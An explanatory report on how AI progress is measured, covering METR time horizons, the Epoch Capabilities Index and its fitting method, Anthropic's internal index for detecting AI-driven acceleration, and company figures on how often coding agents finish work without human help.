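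Nguyen and Fithian tested only two conditions, prediction and equal steps, and assumed that METR's suite meets the others. They count prediction as good if human time accounts for at least about half of the variation in difficulty. METR's suite passes this test overall but not for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the same range where it fails the condition of equal steps.

### Weaker links in other kinds of work

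Human time predicts AI difficulty less reliably outside METR's suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared several benchmarks by how much the odds of failure rise when a task takes humans twice as long. On METR's tasks, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.8. METR considered a benchmark's time horizon meaningless if this factor was below 1.28 for more than half the models.

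Human time and difficulty for AI were more strongly related on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, than in METR's suite, but only very weakly related on questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% for those lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its 50% horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes of video.

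However, a video's length can exceed the time a person needs to answer a question about it, because viewers can skip ahead. METR also measured the length of only the parts of each video needed for the answer. On 3,000 questions, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of that length, which could be due to chance. METR suspects that longer videos, unlike longer programming tasks, don't usually require more steps of reasoning.

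Price was no better as a measure of difficulty for AI in freelance programming. On the SWE-Lancer benchmark, a job's price had no significant correlation with whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

The relationship can also change as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, human time seemed to predict results well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a model answers nearly everything correctly, its few errors may come from faulty questions or gaps in its knowledge, and neither is necessarily more common in long tasks.

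For ordinary computer use, such as filling in forms and editing files, METR had only overall scores, so it had to assume that success fell with task length at the same slope as in its own suite. It estimated time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning. Later results suggest that the assumption was doubtful. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sorted computer tasks by how long a skilled person would take. Of the tasks rated hard by this measure, 76.3% were also hard for AI agents, but so were 44.4% of those rated easy. For example, an agent that works from occasional screenshots may fail to close a moving pop-up window, which a person does without thinking.

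Tasks that take people a long time can also be easy for AI. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* points out that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They gave 41 language models about 12,000 text tasks based on the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. People with experience of each job reported how long its tasks take and rated the models' answers. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

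Mertens and colleagues found that the log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in human time, compared with 1.08 in METR's data. A model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length would succeed at 53% of tasks ten times longer at the first rate, and 34% at the second. In 11 of the 22 groups of occupations, they found no clear relationship. The type of occupation does not explain the difference from METR's result, because the log-odds also fell by only 0.29 for computer and mathematical jobs.

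Errors in the reported times would make the relationship look weaker than it is. But Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference, which they consider implausible. They also removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, which barely changed its slope, from 1.08 to 0.99.

The task design is a more likely explanation. Each prompt contained all the relevant information and asked for an answer of no more than 700 words. Many jobs take people 20 hours because they have to find information, try things out and consult colleagues. This design removed most of that work, so what remained may have been little harder for a model than a short task. The results apply to written work with the information already gathered, and can't show how an agent would do on the whole job.

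A shallow slope also makes time horizons misleading. Suppose a model's log-odds rise by 0.27 on every task, which would raise a 50% success rate to 57%. Its horizon would grow tenfold with the workplace slope but only 1.8-fold with METR's. Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months from their data but prefer to report success rates. The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, a solid improvement but much less dramatic than a doubling every 2.7 months.

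Krsteski and Meyer repeated the comparison of difficulty and human time on 1,676 tasks from several benchmarks, using a simpler form of item response theory that gives every task the same discrimination. The rank correlation between predicted and actual human times, which measures how well the two orderings agree, was 0.42. When they predicted times for a benchmark left out of the fitting, the average correlation was 0.46, but the standard deviation between benchmarks was 0.28, so difficulty predicts human time well for some benchmarks and hardly at all for others.

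The contrast with Liu and colleagues could come partly from the range of task difficulty. If their tasks covered half the range, with the same scatter around the line, the R-squared would fall from 0.81 to 0.52. With a quarter of the range, it would be 0.21, a correlation of 0.46. But Krsteski and Meyer's collection of benchmarks includes METR's very short and very long tasks, so range is probably not the whole explanation. Combining benchmarks that use different agents and ways of estimating human time would also add scatter.

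These results give evaluators good reason to use human time as a measure of difficulty for software tasks like METR's, but little reason to use it in a new field without checking that it predicts difficulty for AI there. In some fields, long tasks may be no harder for AI than short ones. AI success would then barely fall as tasks got longer, and a time horizon calculated from those tasks would mostly reflect that shallow slope.

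### Linear ability and exponential time

Even if human time predicts difficulty perfectly, exponential growth in time horizons need not mean exponential growth in ability. Lewis proposes that human time itself grows exponentially with difficulty:

human time = 10^(difficulty − the person's ability)

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by ten. If an AI model's ability rises at a constant 0.1 units a month, its horizon (the human time of the tasks it can do) grows exponentially, by 26% a month, and doubles every three months.

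Lewis compares the times that people of different ability need for mathematics. An adult recalls a multiplication table far faster than a child can work it out, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer a doctoral exam question that a mathematics student could answer quickly. The times differ enormously, but most people would hesitate to call the student thousands of times better at mathematics. Psychologists have also found that the logarithms of people's times on a task roughly follow a bell curve, and that differences in ability multiply or divide the time.

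Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than contractors at tasks that involved maintaining METR's code, but the engineers already knew the code. Evidence that people differ in speed by a constant factor doesn't show how time depends on difficulty. Psychologists often estimate how long a question takes separately from how hard it is to get right. Lewis merges the two because they tend to rise together, but doing so assumes part of what the argument needs to show.

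Liu and colleagues' results provide a better test, because they estimated difficulty without using time. On METR's tasks, each additional unit of difficulty multiplied human time by roughly the same factor, as Lewis's equation predicts, although the factor was 2.26 instead of 10. Nguyen and Fithian's curve also supports the equation, except between 2 and 30 minutes. So for software tasks, a steady rise in estimated ability is enough to make the horizon grow exponentially.

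This doesn't show that AI ability grows at a constant rate, because the units of ability are equal only if the logistic curve is right, which Lewis doubts. Lewis also suspects that part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 comes from the transition between METR's shortest tasks and its longer ones.

METR and the philosopher Toby Ord both suggest that longer tasks may be harder because they contain more steps that can go wrong. If one failure ruins the task, a model that fails 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and one that fails 0.5% has the same chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, and it adds about 0.7 to the log-odds of success on each step. If a model series halves its error rate every six months, its horizon grows exponentially while its ability, measured in log-odds, grows steadily.

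Lewis prefers the steady version mainly because treating ability as proportional to the horizon makes recent gains, such as that from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, implausibly large. Lewis calculates that, by this standard, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

In reply, a reader on the forum LessWrong proposed taking the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a straight line. Lewis answered that a logarithmic axis makes the chart easier to read but doesn't settle whether ability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. Lewis accepts that the numbers fit either interpretation.

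The best argument for using hours directly is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so an agent that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much, even if it is only slightly more able. Lewis finds this reasonable but notes that the evidence so far is loose. Horizons rose from about one hour to five during 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers' productivity with AI found effects ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, the latter with many caveats.

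## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number for general capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, builds the index from existing scores on 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. METR, by contrast, has to write tasks and time people doing them, and its results apply mainly to software work.

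No single benchmark can measure AI progress for long. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, designed the method behind the index to combine such tests into one long scale.

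### From a patchy table to one scale

In a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, most cells would be empty because nobody runs every model on every test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which would fill about a fifth of the table.

Epoch AI assumes that a score depends on the model's capability and on the benchmark's difficulty and slope:

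expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is item response theory applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and the slope is the benchmark's discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| Model's capability | Expected WeirdML score (slope 0.08) | Expected ARC-AGI score (slope 0.21) |
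|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore good at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, but barely separates those far above or below it.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on one scale. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, so its capability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 30 points harder. If model C scores 73% on the hard benchmark, it is 10 points above that benchmark and 40 points above A. A and C have no benchmark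 in common, so the gap between them could not be determined without B's scores.

In practice, nobody knows the slopes in advance either, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each number, and publishes the average with a 90% interval. The method doesn't use release dates or computing power. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information about its capability. The index can't use Arena-style ratings because its equation requires scores with a minimum and a maximum.

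Some scores come from companies' reports on their own models, and companies may report only the flattering ones. Epoch AI limits this bias by running benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards. It also warns that developers can tune a model for particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind closed ones.

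### What two fixed models secure

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Ho and colleagues set both with WinoGrande, but the index sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so a gap of 0.84 becomes 20 points, and one original unit equals about 24 points. The same conversion applies to every other model. GPT-4, for example, moves from 1.60 to about 125.

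Arena needs to fix only one model's score because Elo's formula already sets the size of a point. In Epoch AI's equation, each benchmark has its own slope, so Epoch must fix a second model's score to set the size of a point.

In theory, according to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain on the index should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. That equality comes from the assumed curve, not from the two models whose scores are fixed. Thermometers have a similar limitation. Lewis notes that mercury and alcohol thermometers give slightly different scales because neither liquid expands perfectly evenly. Setting both to agree at two temperatures would not make them agree at a third.

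Fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 also moves their uncertainty onto every other model's score. Neither fixed score has an uncertainty interval, because Epoch AI set both by definition. Suppose another model is 0.42 original units above GPT-5, which gives it a score of 160. If new results widen the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by a tenth, that model's score drops to 159.1, even though it is still 0.42 units above GPT-5. A model at 180 would drop to 177.3. The effect grows with distance from the fixed models, and all the best current models now score above GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two fixed scores as new models arrive.

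### How old scores move

Epoch AI refits the whole table when it adds models or benchmarks, so a model's value can change even if its own results haven't changed. If new results lower a benchmark's estimated difficulty by 2 points, a model whose value depends mostly on that benchmark will lose nearly 2 points.

The table compares values from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025, with values that Epoch AI took from the index on 1 September 2026.

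| Model | Earlier value | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| o4-mini | 144.9 | 146.4 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 119.1 | 122.6 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 |
| Cerebras-GPT-13B | 72.9 | 82.3 |

The recent models moved by about a point, which put GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro but is well within both models' intervals. The weakest models moved much further. LLaMA-7B used to be 38.6 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and is now 34.0 below it, so the gap has shrunk by 12%.

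New data may not explain all of this, because the earlier fit also included some models from before 2023. Epoch AI found that adding them hardly changed the rankings. The largest jump was five places. However, the distances between models can shrink even if their ranking stays the same. Refitting everything at once avoids the errors that accumulate when school testers link each test only to the previous one, but it means an index value needs a date.

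Claude Fable 5 has the highest September score, 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) are so close to it that the four can't be ranked. The data do not include Gemini 4 Carbon, which led Arena's list in November. Epoch AI's extrapolation of the trend in record-setting models reaches 168.8 on 3 December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0.

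### How well one number works

Ho and colleagues tested the assumption of a single capability by comparing the scores their equation predicts with the actual scores. The average R-squared was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. This is a fairly easy test, because they had fitted the equation to the same scores.

The remaining errors have a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed almost the same data and found a second dimension he named "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

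Estimates for the newest benchmarks are also doubtful. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the benchmarks look harder than they are. The fit also uses averages instead of answers to single questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much without adding information.

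Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users had found the later step less impressive. They suggest that users met the later improvement in stages, through releases such as GPT-4o and o3. They also warn that estimates for the earliest models depend on few scores. Lewis explains the mismatch more simply, saying that the distances come from modelling assumptions and need not match anyone's impressions. Measured by METR's time horizon, the later step was about 30 times as large as the earlier one, so the comparison depends heavily on the choice of scale.

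Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scale could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations where the rate of progress doubled, they could detect the change within two to three months if noise was moderate. But when they simulated steady progress, they still detected a false acceleration 38% of the time on average. At that rate, even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would raise a prior probability of 20% to only about 40%.

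When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real data, they found a break in April 2024. The best models gained 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 a year after it. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold.

### Whether AI sped up in 2024

Epoch AI later dated the break to 8 April 2024 and estimated that growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 index points a year. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. METR's time horizons have also grown faster since 2024, but Lewis doubts that these two results confirm each other.

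Part of the doubt concerns the choice of curve. With a slope of 1, the logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% as equal steps. If scores rose with capability in a straight line, the first step would be more than three times the second. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well, with an R-squared of 0.87 against 0.86 for the logistic curve. Chess officials could choose between two curves because much weaker players won more often than one of the curves predicted. Benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy for the same test. Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall picture, since the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order.

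Lewis is more worried about how benchmarks are designed. Researchers write new tests to distinguish between current models and those they expect soon. If AI progress slowed, and each new benchmark were only slightly harder than the last but much steeper, so that scores rose more for the same gain in capability, scores would still climb quickly from 20% to 80%, as they did when progress was fast. The equation can distinguish this case from fast progress by giving the new benchmarks higher slopes, but only if all benchmarks follow the same curve, shifted and stretched. Lewis considers that assumption dubious.

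AI companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in 2024. In the same period, researchers published many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculated that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, or twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch AI used to limit extreme values. If the hard end of the scale is mainly reasoning tests, "general capability" there mostly means reasoning, and the scores of models built for reasoning will rise faster.

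METR's suite has a similar join between its very short tasks and its longer ones. Lewis finds that models pass this join when they complete about 25% of the tasks, which is also where their progress appears to speed up. If a long task is a chain of 20 steps, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 12% to 36%. In log-odds, the gain on the whole task is nearly twice the gain on a single step. Steady improvement would then look faster once models moved on to the long tasks. This difference in slope between short and long tasks could also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR counted all the short tasks as successes.

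This argument is more damaging to METR's measure than to the index. METR fits one slope per model to short and long tasks together, while Epoch AI estimates a slope for every benchmark. Steeper benchmarks would therefore speed up the index only if the curve were also wrong or the newer tests measured a different mix of abilities. Lewis accepts that the evidence is far from conclusive. Older benchmarks may look shallow only because most of the models in the table are recent and score near the maximum on them.

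Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) presents evidence for a real acceleration. It compares eight possible growth curves on four measures, fitting each curve to earlier results and checking how well it predicts later ones. On three of these measures (the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a mathematics index), the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. From the September 2026 data, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year on the capabilities index and other models gain 6.

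The fourth measure, from the second version of WeirdML, showed steady progress throughout. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML is unusual because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect.

Accurate predictions show that the measured trend bent, but either the models or the tests could have caused the bend. The mathematics index also joins an older, shallower benchmark, MATH Level 5, to newer, steeper ones. Lewis points out that WeirdML, which has no such join, shows no bend. This fits Lewis's account and Epoch AI's explanation equally well.

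Lewis mentions, but did not run, a test that refits the index using only older or only newer benchmarks. A real acceleration should appear in both fits, while one caused by joining the two sets should disappear. But each fit would use even fewer scores, so failing to find an acceleration would prove little. The best models after 2024 also get nearly everything right on the older benchmarks, and many earlier models fail almost everything on the newer ones.

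For a better test, evaluators would write one large set of new tasks together, spread evenly from easy to hard and with similar slopes, and run models from 2023 to 2026 on all of it with the same tools. If progress still sped up in 2024, linking old and new benchmarks could not be the cause. The set should include work that a program can't easily check, because the three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics.

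### Four abilities and human baselines

A single scale works badly when it includes both people and models, because no one order of difficulty suits both. Most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI rebuilt the index with four abilities for each test-taker and added groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability. The equation adds up the weighted abilities and compares the total with the benchmark's difficulty, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. This version predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a version with one ability did.

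| Ability | Typical tests | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, questions on chemistry and biology | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long programming and office tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | General knowledge and reading | Unknown, as nobody has run them on these tests |

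The result for science reflects broad recall more than research ability. On the hardest version of GPQA, the best model scored 94.6% and experts in the relevant field scored 81.2%, but few scientists need to answer questions across a whole discipline.

The human levels also depend partly on assumptions. Only 6% of this larger table has scores, and the researchers' first fits gave different abilities on each run. They had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Four of the ten final runs still placed the human groups differently, and put the best models below average people on puzzles.

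Epoch AI publishes a single general scale and separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI explains that a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall has the mathematics scores expected of a model with 160 overall.

### Converting index points into hours

An index value does not describe any particular piece of work, so Ho and colleagues looked for a conversion into METR's time horizons. They took the models that had both figures, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. On their original scale, the result was:

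time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The R-squared was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for predictions from single benchmarks. The equation gives about 181 minutes for GPT-5, which has a score of 2.65, while METR measured 137 minutes.

By this equation, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 index points. Epoch AI rounds this to 5 points and says only that the relationship held roughly when the index was new. In the September 2026 index values, Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 points above Claude Opus 4.5, and METR's horizon for it is 2.45 times as long. That is 1.3 doublings, or one doubling for every 3.9 points.

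Extending the conversion to stronger models magnifies small differences in the rate. Claude Fable 5 scores 7.5 points above Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 12 hours. Fable 5's horizon would be about 34 hours at 5 points per doubling and about 45 hours at 3.9. METR's January 2026 suite has no tasks long enough to check either estimate.

The conversion depends on a correlation among past models, which may not hold for later ones. The correlation also doesn't show that either measure is accurate, because if the way tests are joined distorts both measures in 2024, they will still be correlated.

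### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index to look for acceleration in its models' capabilities. It introduced this version in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the method notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that Anthropic includes internal benchmarks, so its values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic gives Claude Mythos 5 a value of 161, and Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a value of 162.5. Anthropic (2026) describes these as two configurations of the same model, but neither value can be used to confirm the other because they come from different sets of tests.

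To judge whether progress is accelerating, Anthropic plots the models that set a new record on its index and fits a line with a break at a chosen model. It then divides the slope after the break by the slope before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86.

That ratio depends heavily on Mythos Preview. Anthropic also fitted a single line, rising 13.6 points a year, to eight earlier models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line, equivalent to about five months of extra progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1.0 point above the line, but it did not reduce the ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview and so set no record. One exceptional model can therefore produce a steep slope, and weaker models that follow the old trend cannot reduce it.

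A steeper slope also does not show why progress sped up. Anthropic's safety policy concerns acceleration caused by AI itself, but a company could also get a better model by spending more on training. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. It based this partly on the model's similarity to Mythos 5 in AI research, and partly on the view that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. A review of that model's system card, *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Anthropic's index also suggests the two models perform similarly, but objects that models now pass all of Anthropic's autonomy tests, which leaves the company to rely on impressions.

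## Measures of unaided work inside AI companies

Benchmarks measure AI agents on tasks that evaluators choose. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also published figures on the work agents do for staff or customers and how often people have to step in. These figures cover real work, which METR's tasks only approximate, but the set of tasks isn't fixed, because people choose what to give the agents and their choices change as the models improve.

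### How often OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varies widely by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, it was 79% for tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but 25% for those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

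OpenAI had described an earlier version of its method in September, in a report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classified the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given to coding agents, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI calculated the success rate using only tasks with a clear outcome. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, while the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

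The September figures counted a task as a success even if a researcher helped. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so a 60% success rate would have meant that less than 30% of tasks succeeded without help. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures aren't directly comparable.

### Running time, approvals and interruptions

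Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. It timed each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

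Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A better model may shorten turns by finishing the same job sooner, while users who attempt more ambitious jobs lengthen them. Turn length also grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. This suggests that users' trust and choice of tasks contributed as much to this growth as the models' ability.

New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every step. If that is right, interruptions can become more frequent as users give the agent more autonomy.

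Evidence from Anthropic's own staff is easier to interpret. Between August and December 2025, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If staff had just stopped watching, interventions would have fallen but the success rate would not have risen.

How much a model does unaided also depends on the user's skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to list the decisions made in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert in the subject and about five per instruction from a novice. An AI company's researchers will therefore probably get more unaided work out of a model than the public does.

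### Shares of code and of research work

Google addressed the same question in October in the safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and said that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the process. That month, the news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

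AI can write every line of a change that still needs a human, as when an engineer describes the change, reads the result and asks for one correction. The 88% figure and the one in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, can therefore both be true. AI also wrote most of Google's production code.

The share of code changes that agents make alone also depends on how the work is split into changes. Suppose agents make 12 of 100 changes alone. If they split each of those into three smaller changes, they make 36 of 124 alone, and the unaided share rises from 12% to 29% even though they do the same work.

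Anthropic avoids this problem by weighting tasks by human working time. If Claude leads nine one-hour tasks and a person leads one 27-hour task, Claude leads 90% of the tasks but 25% of the hours. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research and development AI performs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February.

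"Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. A task can therefore count towards Anthropic's 26% even if it doesn't meet OpenAI's requirement of success without intervention. Claude also generates some of the ratings used in the index.

Outsiders can rarely check such figures. METR examined internal data at Anthropic in October, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

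### Why benchmark horizons are so much longer

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the OpenAI and Google figures to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons and compared these with horizons inside the two companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

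A rough calculation shows how the twelve-minute figure can be consistent with agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. The table uses a logistic curve like METR's, drawn through OpenAI's two time bands, with the middle of each band taken as 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
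| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is short because the curve is so flat, as GPT-5's was on METR's tasks. It is also sensitive to small changes in success rates. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change by only 6 minutes.

The choice of success rate affects measured growth even more. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. In the table, the 80% horizon hardly changes between March and October, but the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's benchmark.

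Part of the gap in length probably comes from the conversion. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at a little over an hour, and the best model on Epoch AI's September list scored 7.5 points higher. If 80% horizons lengthen with the index as fast as 50% horizons have, the best model's 80% horizon would be about 3 to 5 hours instead of 26.7. That would still be roughly 15 to 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is a big gap but much smaller than the original factor of 133.

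Familiarity with the project could account for much of the rest. On some tasks, METR's contractors, who were new to the code, took about ten times as long as engineers who knew it. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the project, a task listed at 12 minutes might take one of METR's contractors two hours. Like the contractor, the agent has to find out how the project works.

Naam puts more weight on task selection. Benchmark designers favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so benchmarks leave out much of the messiness of real work. For example, a researcher may ask for something before deciding what a good result looks like, then reject an answer that would have passed an automatic test.

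Some requests may also be impossible, as Naam's critics objected. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to fix a training run that nobody could fix. If a fifth of all requests are like this, no agent can exceed 80% success at any task length, but an agent can reach 50% by succeeding at 62.5% of the possible tasks. Impossible tasks therefore distort an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one.

Estimated human times have a similar effect. Some tasks estimated at 15 minutes will actually take three hours, and agents will often fail them. This lowers the success rate on tasks labeled as short, flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. Timing people on a random sample of OpenAI's tasks would show how large the estimation errors are, and having METR's contractors do some of those tasks would separate out the effect of context.

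Naam's comparison is good evidence that employers shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can safely hand over to AI. It is much weaker evidence that AI is progressing more slowly at work than on benchmarks, because that result depends heavily on the 80% threshold.

### Drift when people delegate different work

These success rates can drift, much as a software team's velocity does, because the people using the agents also choose the tasks being measured. In this invented example, a new model does better on both easy and hard tasks, so researchers give it more hard ones.

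| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of easy tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 20% | 75% | 50% |
| New model | 80% | 40% | 25% | 50% |

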